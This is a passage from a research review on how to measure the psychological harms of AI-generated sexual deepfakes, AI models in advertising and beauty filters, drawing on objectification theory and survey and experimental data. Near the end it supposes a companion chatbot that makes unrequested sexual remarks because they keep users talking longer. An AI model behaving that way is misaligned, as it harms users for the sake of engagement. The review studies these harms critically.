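| Australian teenage study | 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 | AI-related online sexual abuse before 18, of the respondent or a close friend | At least 4% |
| Survey by Thorn, a child protection organisation, cited by Flynn and colleagues | 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 | Sexualised deepfakes | 6% |
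| RMIT-led survey | Over 7,200 adults in three countries | Making, sharing or threatening to release an AI-generated intimate image, since turning 18 | 7% |
| Earlier survey cited by Flynn and colleagues | 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and Britain | Making, sharing or threatening to share a digitally altered nude or sexualised image | Over 14% |
| Steel | 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 | Making a sexualised AI image without consent | 36.3% |

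Question wording probably explains much of the difference between 2 and 14 per cent. A "digitally altered" image need not involve AI, so the question covers a face pasted onto a naked body with ordinary editing software. It also covers threats, so someone who was threatened but never saw an image might answer yes to this question and no to one about deepfake pornography.

Age also matters, since younger adults reported more abuse in the RMIT-led survey, but it cannot explain why Steel's figure is six times as high as Thorn's. Thorn's sample spans eight years of age, five of which overlap with Steel's. If 36.3 per cent of the 13- to 17-year-olds in Thorn's sample had been victims, and the ages were evenly spread, the overall figure would have been about 23 per cent (5/8 × 36.3) even if nobody older had been affected. Abuse may have increased between the two surveys, but the Australian study,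 conducted in early 2026, found a low rate even though it included close friends. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* describes that sample as nationally representative, and Steel describes his the same way.

Chance does not explain the gap either, because with 557 participants it could move Steel's estimate by only about four percentage points in either direction. Careless answers are a more serious problem in surveys about rare experiences. If 5 per cent of people answer at random and half of them say "yes", they add about 2.5 points, enough to account for the entire lowest estimate in the table. But careless answers could raise an estimate from 6 per cent to 36 only if more than two thirds of Steel's participants had answered at random.

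This leaves differences in who took part and in how they understood the questions. More than half of Steel's participants said they had created an image with a nudification tool. American teenagers may really use these tools that much, or some participants may have counted images that adults would not regard as sexual. Researchers could find out by asking some participants to describe in words what the image showed. Until they do, it would be unwise to treat 36 per cent as the rate for teenagers in general.

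Counts of reports measure how often people report images rather than how much harm the images cause. *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*, from the charity the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), covers Report Remove, a service through which British children can report sexual images of themselves. In 2025, the service received 397 reports involving images that the child believed someone had faked. In the first half of 2026, it received 420. The rate has roughly doubled, but children have only been able to mark images as faked since 2025, and some of the rise may come from more children knowing about the service.

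Most victims never appear in such counts. In the Australian study, 13.2 per cent of teenage victims of online sexual abuse had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline, while 18.7 per cent had told an AI chatbot. A researcher who recruited victims through clinics and the police would miss most of them, and those who sought help may well have been harmed more than the rest.

### Outsiders' ratings of harm

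Depicted people are hard to find, so it may be easier to ask a large panel how harmful the images are. Eaton, Scott and colleagues took a similar approach in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*, with 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant saw one of six AI-generated nude pictures, each showing an invented Black, East Asian or white woman or man. The three women had the same body apart from skin tone, as did the three men, but the faces differed. Participants imagined that someone had used an app to undress a clothed photograph from social media and then shared the result. They rated the harm to the victim from 1 to 5.

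The average ratings for the harm of creating the image were:

| Comparison | Higher average | Lower average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of the victim | Women, 4.17 | Men, 4.04 | 0.13 |
| Sex of the rater | Women, 4.23 | Men, 3.98 | 0.25 |
| Country of the rater | Australia, 4.19 | United States, 3.96 | 0.23 |
| Race of female victims, American raters only | White, 4.11 | Black, 3.78 | 0.33 |

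Everyone read the same story, so all raters were judging the same harm. Replacing a panel of women with a panel of men would lower the rating by a quarter of a point, though nothing would have changed for the victim. The higher rating for female victims might partly reflect a correct belief, because women do report worse effects. The lower rating for Black women is difficult to defend in this way. Flynn and colleagues write that technology-facilitated sexual violence often affects women more when they also face other kinds of discrimination. British and Australian raters' scores did not differ significantly by the victim's race.

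The differences are modest, and all groups thought the harm was considerable. But the averages are so close to the top of the scale that raters had little room to distinguish serious from devastating harm. The three questions about harm also had alphas of only .61 and .63, below the usual minimum of .70.

Outsiders also respond to details that may matter little to the victim. In *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026), 7,231 people judged imaginary cases. They considered fake images of intimate partners less acceptable than those of celebrities, and images for sharing more unacceptable than images for private use. The depicted person cannot know whether a private image will stay private, and Kim found this uncertainty as bad as the exposure itself. PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* reports that, among strangers who look at such images,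 women were far more likely than men to feel empathy for the person depicted.

Victims' own answers should be the main measure of severity, but the wording of the questions matters. Stella said, "I don't feel like a victim," because she felt she was part of what had happened. If a survey had asked whether she was a victim of abuse, she might have said no. Asking whether someone made, shared or threatened to share a sexual image of her without her consent is safer.

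### People who fear an image that may not exist

AI image tools can also affect people who have not been depicted. More than a third of the teenagers in the Australian study were concerned that someone could use AI to make fake images of them or of people they cared about, many times the number who reported AI-related abuse. Their concern is understandable, because people have made such images from class photographs and yearbooks. When Grok produced an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days, any woman with a picture on X had reason to worry that she could be depicted too.

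Objectification theory can explain part of this, since these people expect an objectifying gaze. But they may respond by withdrawing from public view. They might delete photographs, make their accounts private, stay out of a team picture or turn down a job that involves public attention. Stella, who had already experienced the abuse, now sends photographs only to close friends and family. Flynn and colleagues mention research that describes deepfakes circulating on X as a means of silencing women. A woman who gives up public life in this way has lost something important, even if withdrawing keeps her anxiety and body surveillance low.

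Stated concern is not evidence of harm. The Australian question combined worry about oneself with worry about others, and a teenager can be concerned without losing sleep or changing their behaviour. Researchers should ask what people have stopped doing in the past year, and why. Better still, they could survey pupils at several schools repeatedly. If a case then became known at one of the schools, they could see what changed among pupils who were never depicted.

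Widespread fear also makes it harder to measure harm to people who have been depicted. Suppose depicted women score 10 on an anxiety scale and other women score 7, but both groups would have scored 5 if the tools did not exist. Comparing the two groups suggests that the tools raised depicted women's anxiety by 3 points, when they actually raised it by 5. The comparison also misses the 2-point increase among other women.

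### Trauma, anxiety and functioning

To cover the harms that victims describe, a study needs several instruments from outside objectification research. Clinical psychologists already have short, widely used questionnaires for some of them:

| Instrument | What it measures | Period | Limitation for depicted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-5 (PTSD Checklist) | 20 symptoms of post-traumatic stress, each scored 0 to 4 | Past month | Treats watchfulness as a symptom even if the danger continues |
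| GAD-7 | 7 symptoms of anxiety, each scored 0 to 3 | Past two weeks | Does not identify what the person fears |
| PHQ-9 | 9 symptoms of depression, each scored 0 to 3 | Past two weeks | Does not show whether self-objectification played a part |
| WHODAS 2.0 | Difficulties in daily life, including work, relationships and taking part in the community | Past 30 days | Misses opportunities lost without the person's knowledge |

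Under the American diagnostic manual, post-traumatic stress disorder requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Clinicians may disagree about whether a fabricated image qualifies. Researchers using the PCL-5 can avoid this dispute by reporting the symptom score without a diagnosis. They should also ask whether threats are continuing and whether the image has reappeared, because a high score for watchfulness has a different meaning when a woman's harasser is still posting images than when she has heard nothing for five years.

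The PHQ-9 includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm, so anyone who uses it with victims needs a plan for responding quickly to worrying answers.

Researchers need a measure of shame that is not about weight. They could adapt the mirror-based shame scale that Kilpela and colleagues used, asking depicted people to imagine instead that a colleague has seen the image. Because the new wording changes what the scale measures, researchers would have to test it again before relying on the scores.

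For the remaining harms, researchers will probably have to write new questions. They could ask how many people the victim has had to convince that the image is false, how many still doubt her, and how likely she thinks it is to resurface within a year. Questions about reputation should cover specific events, such as a lost job or a friend who broke off contact, because these are easier to verify than a general impression. Psychologists have begun to develop scales that measure the abuse itself. *Measuring Image-Based Sexual Abuse (IBSA) (2025)* presents a validated scale of childhood experiences, but a study of AI images would still need to find out whether each image was fabricated.

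A victim may discover an image months after someone made it, and her distress will usually start with the discovery, so researchers need both dates. If they asked only when the image was made, they could mistake months when she did not know about it for months when she was coping well.

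## Measuring effects on viewers and on people who alter their own image

Objectification theory fits women who see AI-made models in their feeds, or who smooth their own faces with a filter, better than it fits victims of deepfakes. Researchers can also run experiments with these women, because it is usually acceptable to show someone a picture of an invented woman or ask her to try a filter. But pictures of beautiful people can make viewers unhappy for reasons unrelated to objectification, for example because they think the model is prettier than they are.

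### Sexualised pictures of real and invented women

*Viewing sexualized selfies triggers self-objectification and dehumanization among young women* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment with pictures of real women. Researchers randomly assigned 256 American students to look at 13 pictures of sexualised peers, non-sexualised peers or landscapes. Women who saw the sexualised peers then mentioned their own appearance more often in the "I am" task than the other two groups did. They also rated the women in the pictures lower on human traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The pictures showed ordinary young women, so self-objectification can apparently rise without exposure to perfect bodies.

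Research on invented women has mostly measured other outcomes. In a master's thesis on virtual influencers, which are invented characters with their own social media accounts, Popa found that very human-looking ones lowered viewers' appearance self-esteem and body satisfaction. Part of the effect came from viewers comparing themselves with the characters. Fan, Shamshudeen and Rahamad (2024), in *Empowering Chinese Young Female Fans on Social Media through Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 21 young women who follow virtual influencers, and many described similar comparisons. But the interviews also covered human celebrities, so it is hard to tell whether the celebrities or the virtual influencers had affected the women.

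Experimenters need pictures that resemble what people see. For *Characteristics of Human-Like Virtual Profiles in Relation to Audience Reach and Engagement*, Lebrecht, Tam and colleagues (2026) coded 157 popular female virtual profiles on Instagram, including whether the character's bust or hips were markedly exaggerated relative to her waist. A second coder checked a fifth of the profiles, with a kappa of .76 for the coding as a whole, so other researchers could reasonably use the same rules to select pictures. Popular male characters would be harder to study, since Lebrecht and colleagues found only five. Characters that were obviously computer-generated accounted for 7 of the 12 videos with more than 20 million views, which suggests that many viewers know without a label that the woman is unreal.

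*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* includes a user study that measured the sexualisation of AI-made pictures, not their effects on viewers. In the study, 60 young social media users in Britain, all women or non-binary people, rated 1,200 pictures of women, men and non-binary people, with three people rating each picture. They placed 22 per cent of the pictures in the more sexualised half of a six-point scale. The paper reports that prompts with supposedly ugly features, such as a wide nose, led to more sexualised pictures.

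These ratings describe the pictures and don't measure how the raters felt. The paper describes agreement on sexualisation as high, but Krippendorff's alpha was only .57, and Krippendorff advises against drawing even tentative conclusions below .667. Raters also saw the prompt above each picture, which may have influenced them. Each person rated about 60 pictures, several times as many as viewers see in most experiments, so the study could have measured state self-objectification before and after with little extra work. It would still have needed a comparison group that rated other pictures.

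### What an AI label might change

Psychologists have reasons to expect that labelling a picture as AI-made could either help or harm viewers. If viewers suffer because they compare themselves with the woman in the picture, a label might help, since they would know that nobody has that body and might stop judging their own against it. But a label might make things worse if women take it to mean that a company can replace them with a body made to order. This resembles fungibility, one of Nussbaum's features of objectification.

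Labelling an image as AI-made may also make no difference. In Axios' *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), Brooke Bennett, who directs a body image laboratory at Clemson University, suggests that a viewer may know that the woman in an image is AI-made but assume that other people don't know and will expect the viewer to look like that woman. This explanation is compatible with objectification theory, because the viewer is worrying about how others will look at her.

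| What viewers conclude from the label | Comparison with the woman pictured | Feeling objectified | Body satisfaction or self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her body is not real, so it does not count" | Falls | Stays the same | Rises |
| "Women are replaceable" | Stays the same | Rises | Falls |
| "Other people will still expect me to look like that" | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

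More than one of these effects may occur at once. If a label raises body satisfaction by 0.2 points because women compare themselves with the image less, but lowers it by 0.2 points because they feel replaceable, an experiment that measures only satisfaction will find no effect. Researchers therefore have to measure comparison and objectification as well.

The second prediction is the subject of three studies at Florida State University. Crolic, in *How Disclosure of Synthetic Humans in Advertising Shapes Women's Self-Esteem*, predicts that disclosing the use of AI-made models will make people feel more objectified, and that this will lower women's self-esteem. All the advertisements in the studies show synthetic people, and only some participants see a label:

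| Study | Participants | What differs between groups | What participants rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing advertisement | 597 people | Label or no label; gender | Objectification |
| Clothing advertisement | 290 women | Label or no label | Objectification and self-esteem |
| Perfume advertisement | 384 women | Label or no label; picture of a body or a face | Self-esteem |

Crolic's poster describes these designs but reports no results, so whether the prediction is right remains an open question. A clear strength of the designs is that people with and without the label see the same pictures. But the label tells participants both that a computer or AI made the models and that "they are not real people", so if it has an effect, researchers will not know which part of the message caused it. The ratings of objectification may also reflect how participants think the advertisement treats women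 rather than how they see themselves.

The perfume study could provide the most specific evidence. If labels do harm by making bodies seem replaceable, their effect should be larger for a body than for a face. However, with about 96 women in each of the four groups, the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference in effect only if it is at least 0.57 standard deviations, which would be large for one line of small print. The women also rate only their self-esteem, so the study cannot show that feeling objectified caused any change.

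### Experiments with AI labels

So far, labels have done little to protect viewers. In *Filtering Trust* (2026), 296 women looked at ten AI-made Instagram pictures of female content creators, and the researchers told half the women about the role of AI. Body satisfaction fell in both groups on two measures, and the size of the fall did not differ significantly. The women who were told about the AI lost more trust in technology, so they had evidently taken in the information.

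Everyone in the experiment saw pictures of AI-made women. Without a comparison group that saw landscapes, the experiment can't show how much of the fall came from the pictures and how much from answering questions about one's body twice. The results rule out a label solving the problem, but with only about 148 women in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

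*Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026) also measured comparison. Young adults saw a label, received a short lesson about AI-generated influencers, had both, or had neither. Both the label and the lesson helped people recognise the influencers as artificial, but recognising them did not prevent harmful comparisons, which is evidence against the idea that viewers disregard an unreal body. People who felt they knew more after the lesson reported better well-being, though confident people may have felt better to begin with. Popa's disclaimer did not reduce the effects of virtual influencers either.

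Similarly, York University's *Some disclaimers may even harm at-risk women* describes a review in which 11 studies found that labels on retouched photographs did not reduce body dissatisfaction. Some labels made it worse among women who were already very unhappy with their bodies, and women with restrictive eating habits ate less after seeing a model with a warning label. Studies of AI labels should therefore measure body dissatisfaction and eating habits beforehand, because an average effect of zero could hide harm to a vulnerable minority.

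None of these experiments compared sexualised AI pictures with non-sexualised ones, and all except Crolic's report effects on comparison, body image and well-being rather than objectification. They show that AI-generated pictures of women can affect viewers much as photographs do, but cannot show that objectification is the reason.

Future experiments should also test the effect of a picture's label separately from that of its true origin. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* did this with 817 American adults, who saw either a photograph or an AI-made portrait of the same people, with or without a statement that AI had made it. Participants thought the AI-made portraits looked better, but they rated a picture's quality lower when it was labelled as AI-made. Adding a measure of body satisfaction to this design would show whether women react to the flawless picture or to being told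 that it is artificial.

### Filters on one's own face

A filtered selfie differs from a picture of a model because the idealised person is recognisably the viewer. When the Axios reporter asked ChatGPT to make her slimmer in a photograph, the result still looked like her and had no obvious signs of editing. *Filters of Identity* (2025) uses objectification theory to argue that beauty filters lead people, especially women, to see themselves as an observer would. The argument is plausible, but self-discrepancy theory offers another explanation. In that theory, people become distressed when they notice a gap between their actual self and their ideal self, and a filter shows them an image of that ideal.

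There is little evidence to decide between them. *When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, the October 2026 review, screened 517 records and found only eight suitable studies. It also interprets AI broadly, so the eight include research on cartoon avatars and virtual make-up.

The most informative experiment in the review is by Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz (2025). Of 187 American adults, 63 used a slimming filter on their own image, 79 watched someone else use it, and 45 used a filter that changed only the colours of their own image. The colour filter is a good control because looking at oneself on a screen might raise self-objectification even without slimming. People who slimmed their own image made the strongest comparisons. In the statistical analysis, these comparisons accounted for part of the filter's effect on self-objectification and on the wish to lose weight.

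Some accounts of the experiment go further than this. Reynolds (2025) headlines the finding *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others*, and the review similarly concludes that comparing oneself with one's own idealised image causes more distress. But the review's results are mainly about stronger comparison, and the clearest differences in body image are between the slimming filter and the colour filter. The unequal groups also call for caution. The researchers excluded people who used the wrong filter, and if these people differed from the rest, the groups were no longer fully random.

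The effect of a filter also seems to depend on its purpose. Caravelli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 340 American students about TikTok filters. Both flattering and "goofy" filters were linked to worries about appearance, but only the flattering ones were still linked when the researchers analysed the two together. In a British survey of 536 filter users by Javornik and colleagues (2022), people who used filters to present an ideal self accepted themselves less. Those who used them to show their true self, or to transform themselves for fun, accepted themselves slightly more. Everyone in the survey used filters, so it cannot show that any kind of filter is better than none.

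The review interprets such results as evidence that only idealised images do harm, but the experiment it cites in support, by Fiedler and colleagues (2025), cannot show that realistic copies are harmless. In the experiment, 60 people saw realistic virtual humans, some made from scans of their own bodies, and identified more with a virtual human that resembled them. The review's table lists self-esteem and concern about body shape as characteristics of the participants, not as outcomes.

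The results of a small experiment with cartoon avatars may fit objectification theory better than self-discrepancy theory. Sinlapanuntakul and Zachry (2025) asked 32 people to work together in video calls, sometimes on camera and sometimes as animated avatars. Participants had much higher self-esteem when using the avatars (*d* = 1.05) and said they felt less self-conscious. Only eight said that their avatar showed their ideal self, while 21 said it showed their actual self, which counts against the review's suggestion that avatars bring people closer to their ideal selves. Perhaps participants felt better because nobody could see them, or because the avatars were new to them. The researchers did not measure self-objectification.

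Weak evidence suggests that children may be more vulnerable. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, a survey of 302 children in Mexico, found average body satisfaction of 3.0 among those with low exposure to generative AI and 2.1 among those with high exposure. The paper reports that exposure accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in body satisfaction, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 17 per cent. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. The difference in satisfaction may also arise partly because children who dislike how they look are more interested in altering their pictures.

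### Body surveillance as a moderator or a mediator

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest surveys of AI beauty filters, reported in *AI Beauty Filters, and Appearance Self-Esteem*. They surveyed 468 users in India, 293 of them women, and then 312 users of a single app, BeautyPlus Cam. In the first survey, heavier users tended to have a poorer body image (a standardised coefficient of .65), more fear that others would judge their looks (.39) and lower appearance self-esteem (.25). The .65 is much higher than the average correlation of .19 between sexualising media and self-objectification. Both surveys asked about everything at one time, so it may partly reflect people turning to filters because they already disliked their appearance.

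Garg and colleagues include body surveillance as a moderator, which is a variable that changes how strongly a cause affects an outcome. In objectification theory it is a mediator, a step through which the cause works. This may sound like a technical detail, but it changes what the results mean. Suppose that filter use really does lead people to check their appearance more. With invented numbers, the relationships might be:

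surveillance = 3 + 0.3 × days of filter use per week

distress = 1 + 0.2 × days of filter use + 0.5 × surveillance

Each extra day of use then adds 0.2 points of distress directly and 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 points through surveillance, or 0.35 in total. About 43 per cent of the added distress (0.15 / 0.35) therefore comes through surveillance, the step that objectification theory describes. People who stopped using filters would also check their appearance less.

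If surveillance is a moderator, filter use need not affect it at all. It only determines how much harm a filter does:

effect of one day of filter use on distress = 0.05 + 0.1 × surveillance

Someone with a surveillance score of 2 would gain 0.25 points of distress from each day of use, and someone with a score of 6 would gain 0.65. An evaluator could use this result to identify people at risk. But it would provide no evidence that filters make anyone self-objectify, and the evaluator could not calculate how much of the harm the theory explains.

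The wrong model can also make filters look safer than they are. A moderator analysis compares people with the same level of surveillance. If the first pair of equations is correct, this comparison leaves out the harm that filters cause by increasing surveillance, and each day of use appears to add 0.2 points of distress instead of 0.35.

Surveillance could both moderate and mediate a filter's effect on distress. People who habitually check their looks may react more strongly to a filter, and using it may make them check even more. A survey that measures surveillance only once cannot distinguish an existing habit from an increase caused by the filter. Researchers would need to measure surveillance before the experiment, randomly assign people to a beautifying filter or a colour filter for a few weeks, and then measure surveillance again before measuring distress. The initial score can serve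 as the moderator and the change in score as the mediator.

### Earlier experiments with virtual bodies

Psychologists studied altered self-images in virtual reality long before AI filters became popular. They were interested in the Proteus effect, people's tendency to take on characteristics of the virtual body they control. Stanford News (2013) gives the example of people behaving more confidently when their avatar is taller than they are.

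*The embodiment of sexualized virtual selves* (Fox, Bailenson and Tricase, 2013) tested whether controlling a sexualised avatar affects how much women think about their own bodies. Using headsets, 86 women each controlled either a sexualised or a non-sexualised avatar in a virtual world. Some avatars had the participant's own face and others had a stranger's. Afterwards, women with sexualised avatars reported more thoughts about their bodies than women with non-sexualised ones.

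The experiment compared sexualised with non-sexualised bodies, which most later research on filters has not done, so it tests objectification theory more directly. But it is old and small, with about 21 women in each of the four groups. Evaluators should not apply its results to deepfakes, even though an avatar with one's own face on a sexualised body looks much like a face swap. Unlike victims of deepfakes, the women in the experiment had agreed to take part, controlled the body themselves and could take the headset off.

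### Self-objectification, comparison and the ideal self

Suppose a woman sees a slim virtual influencer in a bikini and feels worse. She may have thought the influencer's waist was smaller than hers, which is social comparison. She may have been reminded of the figure she wishes she had, which is a gap between her actual and ideal self. Or she may have started to wonder how her own waist looks to other people, which is self-objectification. A questionnaire about body satisfaction would give the same result in all three cases.

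| Process | How to measure it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Social comparison | Ask how much she compared her body with the one in the picture | Idealised bodies have a larger effect than average ones, whether or not they are sexualised |
| Gap between actual and ideal self | Ask her to rate how she looks and how she would like to look, before and after | Her rating of her looks falls, or her ideal rises |
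| Self-objectification | Use the "I am" sentences or the three-item state scale | Sexualised pictures have a larger effect than non-sexualised pictures of the same bodies |

Researchers should report people's ratings of their actual and ideal looks separately, as well as the gap between them. If a woman rates her looks at 6 and her ideal at 8, the gap is 2. It grows to 3 whether her rating of her looks falls to 5 or her ideal rises to 9. In virtual make-up experiments that the review describes, Javornik and colleagues (2021) found that the gap widened among people with high appearance self-esteem, mainly because they rated their real looks lower. In another of the experiments, it narrowed among people with lower self-esteem because their ideal fell. Averaging the gap across all participants could have hidden both changes.

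Self-objectification and body satisfaction do not always change together. In *#SexyBodyPositive*, young women felt less satisfied with their bodies after seeing sexualised pictures that matched the usual beauty ideal, and more satisfied after seeing sexualised pictures of bodies that did not. Self-objectification did not differ among these two groups and a third that saw non-sexualised body-positive pictures. This suggests that comparison with an ideal mattered more than sexualisation. But all three groups looked at bodies, so self-objectification may have risen equally in each.

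An experiment can separate these explanations by varying sexualisation and idealisation independently. Researchers could show each of four groups of women a different kind of picture, with bodies that are either idealised or average and either sexualised or not, and show a fifth group landscapes. Image generators make this easier than with photographs, because researchers can keep the same face, pose and background and change only the body or the clothes. People would still need to check the pictures, since a generator may also change the expression or make the person pictured look younger.

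In the equivalent experiment for people who alter their own image, one group would use a slimming filter, another would use a filter that makes the picture more sexual without changing the person's shape, and a third would use a filter that changes only the colours. In both experiments, participants should do the "I am" task before answering any questions about comparison or ideal looks, because those questions would themselves draw attention to the body.

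## Deciding whether a machine can be the observer or the object

Objectification theory describes how a woman learns to see herself as other people see her. Image generators and chatbots have no eyes, sexual desire or social standing, so researchers who apply the theory to AI have to decide whether a machine can take the place of the human observer, and whether a persona can take the place of the woman.

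The 1997 paper can support either answer to whether a machine can be the observer. In a passage quoted by Zola and Engeln, Fredrickson and Roberts wrote that women may attend to observers of their looks who are "real or imagined, present or anticipated". If an imagined observer is enough, it should not matter that a machine cannot see. But the paper also defines sexual objectification as treatment in which a woman's body is "valued predominantly for its use to (or consumption by) others", as quoted in *My Physical Appearance at the Center of Others’ Concerns* (Chevallereau, Stinglhamber and colleagues, 2021). A program has no use for a body, so under this definition there must also be people who want to use or consume it.

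### The imagined gaze

*Interacting Like a Body*, a 2010 experiment by the psychologist Tamar Saguy and colleagues, shows that a belief about an observer can change how someone behaves, even when the observer does not exist. Students sat alone with a camera and had two minutes to introduce themselves to a partner who was supposedly in the next room. They believed that this partner, a man or a woman, was watching them from the neck down, watching from the neck up, or only listening. According to National Geographic's *How objectification silences women*, women who thought a man was watching their bodies spoke for just under a minute and a half. They used the full two minutes if they thought the partner was a woman, or a man who could only hear them. Men used the full time in every condition.

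The women reacted to the belief that a man was watching, so nobody has to be looking. But the same camera had no such effect when they thought a woman was watching. UConn Today's *When Men Stare, Women Say Less* (2010) quotes the study's conclusion that what mattered was "a male's gaze and not simply any gaze". If the observer's sex makes that much difference, an observer without a sex, such as a machine, might have no effect. The experiment is weak evidence for that, though, because its 114 women were split across six conditions, and with about 19 in each it could easily have missed a smaller reaction to a woman watching.

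In a questionnaire after the experiment, both women and men said they felt more like a body than a real person when the camera pointed at their bodies, but 61 per cent of the women disliked that camera, compared with 36 per cent of the men. Perhaps a camera is enough to make people feel like a body, while its effect on their behaviour depends on who they think is behind it.

Zola and Engeln's experiment, which filmed women doing sums, fits this reading. Body surveillance during the task averaged 2.25 on a seven-point scale among women who were not filmed, 2.72 among those who were, and 2.80 among those who also expected men to evaluate the video. Being filmed without expecting male evaluation therefore accounted for 0.47 of the 0.55-point rise, or about 85 per cent. This does not show that a machine caused the rise by itself, because the women in the camera-only group had read that a female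 researcher might review the video, and the camera's screen had briefly shown them their own bodies.

That screen may have worked like a mirror. Liu and colleagues include catching sight of one's own reflection among the possible triggers of state self-objectification. A mirror cannot judge anyone, so the woman presumably imagines an observer, based on years of experience with people. A chatbot that comments on her waist could remind her of those same people, even if she knows that no one else will read the conversation. *Filters, algorithms, and the “imagination tax”* applies the idea to whole platforms, describing algorithms and filters as part of a "digital gaze" that young Chinese women internalise. But these women also get feedback from other users, so some of their observers are still human.

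An Italian experiment came close to testing a machine observer, though that was not its purpose. In *Do Self-Objectified Women Believe Themselves to Be Free?*, Baldissarri, Andrighetto and colleagues (2019) asked 105 women to join a website for sharing lecture notes and upload a webcam photograph. A computer script then displayed a message from Matteo, an invented senior member. The message told some women they were accepted because they looked pretty, told others it was because their profile was well written, and gave the rest no reason. The women then rated how much they felt like an instrument, a thing or a body, and how much they felt like a human being. Subtracting the second rating from the first gave −1.34 for women accepted for their looks, −3.42 for those accepted for their profile and −3.18 for those given no reason. All three groups felt more human than not, but the women accepted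 for their looks clearly less so.

A script sent every word, so the effect did not require a real man with real desires. It may still have required the women to believe there was one. Nobody has shown what would have happened if the website had told them that the compliment was automatic.

### When people know that the observer is a machine

Research on people who know that a machine is judging them comes mainly from shops, offices and job interviews. Some of it suggests that a machine's opinion hurts less than a person's. In *Service robots agency and embarrassing service encounters*, customers expected to feel less embarrassed in front of a robot than in front of an employee because they thought the robot had less agency, which includes the ability to make moral or social judgements. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people react less negatively to an unfavourable decision when it comes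 from AI because they think it is fairer. *Robots are judging me* describes research in which job applicants found video interviews less personal when an algorithm analysed them, although they met no human either way. If body shame depends on somebody's social judgement, a chatbot's remark should cause less of it than a man's.

Other evidence shows that people respond to being monitored by a machine. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) ran two experiments in which students thought up ideas for a theme park during a video call. Either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them and told them they were not producing enough ideas. The feed was another account the researchers had set up. Students who believed AI was monitoring them performed worse and criticised the monitoring more. In three of the paper's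 four experiments, people also felt less autonomy under algorithmic surveillance than under human surveillance.

Schlund and Zitek argue that people restrict what they do because they expect an algorithm to misread them. They quote a student who said of exams monitored by AI, "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now". She was making herself into something like an object because she feared being falsely accused of cheating, not because of how she looked. A woman who knows that software is scanning her photographs might similarly feel constrained without feeling ashamed, and a study that measured only shame would miss this.

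To test which view is right about sexual remarks, researchers could show women the same comment on their photograph and vary only what the women are told about it. One group would hear that a man wrote it, another that an AI system wrote it and nobody else will read it, and a third that an AI system wrote it and male employees will read it. If self-objectification rises equally in all three groups, attention to the body is enough to cause it. If it rises only where a man is involved, the machine matters mainly because it connects the woman to other people.

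### The people who prompt, build and view

Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, argues for treating AI as a tool in human hands. On this account, the makers of deepfakes often care more about humiliating a woman than convincing anyone that the image is real. In 2018, a fabricated pornographic video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub circulated in retaliation for her outspokenness. Few people believed it, according to Mahr, but a wave of sexual abuse and rape threats followed. The people threatening Ayyub had power over her that the software did not.

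Developers can also influence who is harmed before any user has chosen a victim. The defunct app DeepNude could realistically undress only women, because its developers had trained it exclusively on images of women's bodies. Mahr attributes this choice to their assumption that the customers would be men. The article presents an argument about power and does not test whether power is necessary for self-objectification. It does show that a complete description of such an app must include its developers, as well as the software and the person who uploads a photograph.

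A machine can trigger self-objectification, as a mirror can, without treating anyone as an object in the sense that a person does. Evaluators who write that "the chatbot objectified her" risk understating the responsibility of the people involved. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) warns that those who run AI systems can avoid guilt by shifting moral responsibility to the program. For a fabricated image, a study should record who requested it, who built and offered the tool, who shared it and who looked at it.

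The case is harder when a chatbot makes a sexual remark that nobody requested and the developers may not have intended. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) points out that a system can treat its users as "optimisable profiles" while working exactly as designed, so a test for malfunctions would find nothing wrong. A companion app that adjusts itself to keep people talking might make more sexual remarks because some users stay longer when it does. The company would still be responsible for choosing that goal and for leaving the remarks in place. But an evaluator who required proof of sexual intent would find no objectification, however the user felt.

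### Feeling seen as less than human, and by whom

Metadehumanisation refers to how human the target thinks other people consider her. Researchers can use it to measure what happens between the event and the distress. Because it concerns her own perception, they need neither a visible body nor proof of anyone's intention.

Chevallereau and colleagues tested it in three experiments with 366 women in total. Each woman read a short introduction by Antoine, an invented user of a dating site, and saw seven questions that he wanted to ask her. For half the women, four of the questions were about appearance, such as whether she wore make-up to be feminine, and for the others only one was. Women who got more questions about their appearance felt more dehumanised in every experiment:

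| Experiment | Mostly appearance questions | Mostly other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 French-speaking women | 3.25 | 1.85 | 1.40 |
| 120 women, most of them native English speakers | 3.90 | 2.93 | 0.97 |
| 106 students, most of them native French speakers | 3.02 | 1.98 | 1.04 |

The average scores stayed below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so most women probably did not think that Antoine saw them as subhuman. But a few questions on a screen raised the average by roughly 1 to 1.4 points.

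The second and third experiments also measured emotions. Women who received the appearance questions were angrier and, less consistently, sadder. Metadehumanisation statistically accounted for some or all of these differences, though Chevallereau and colleagues caution that they did not manipulate it directly and so cannot prove that it caused them. It did not account for guilt, which the researchers measured with items that included feeling ashamed and disgusted with oneself. This matters for AI because shame about one's own body is a link in the 1997 chain. A woman who is furious that a stranger had a chatbot undress her but has no doubts about her own body would score low on shame and high on metadehumanisation.

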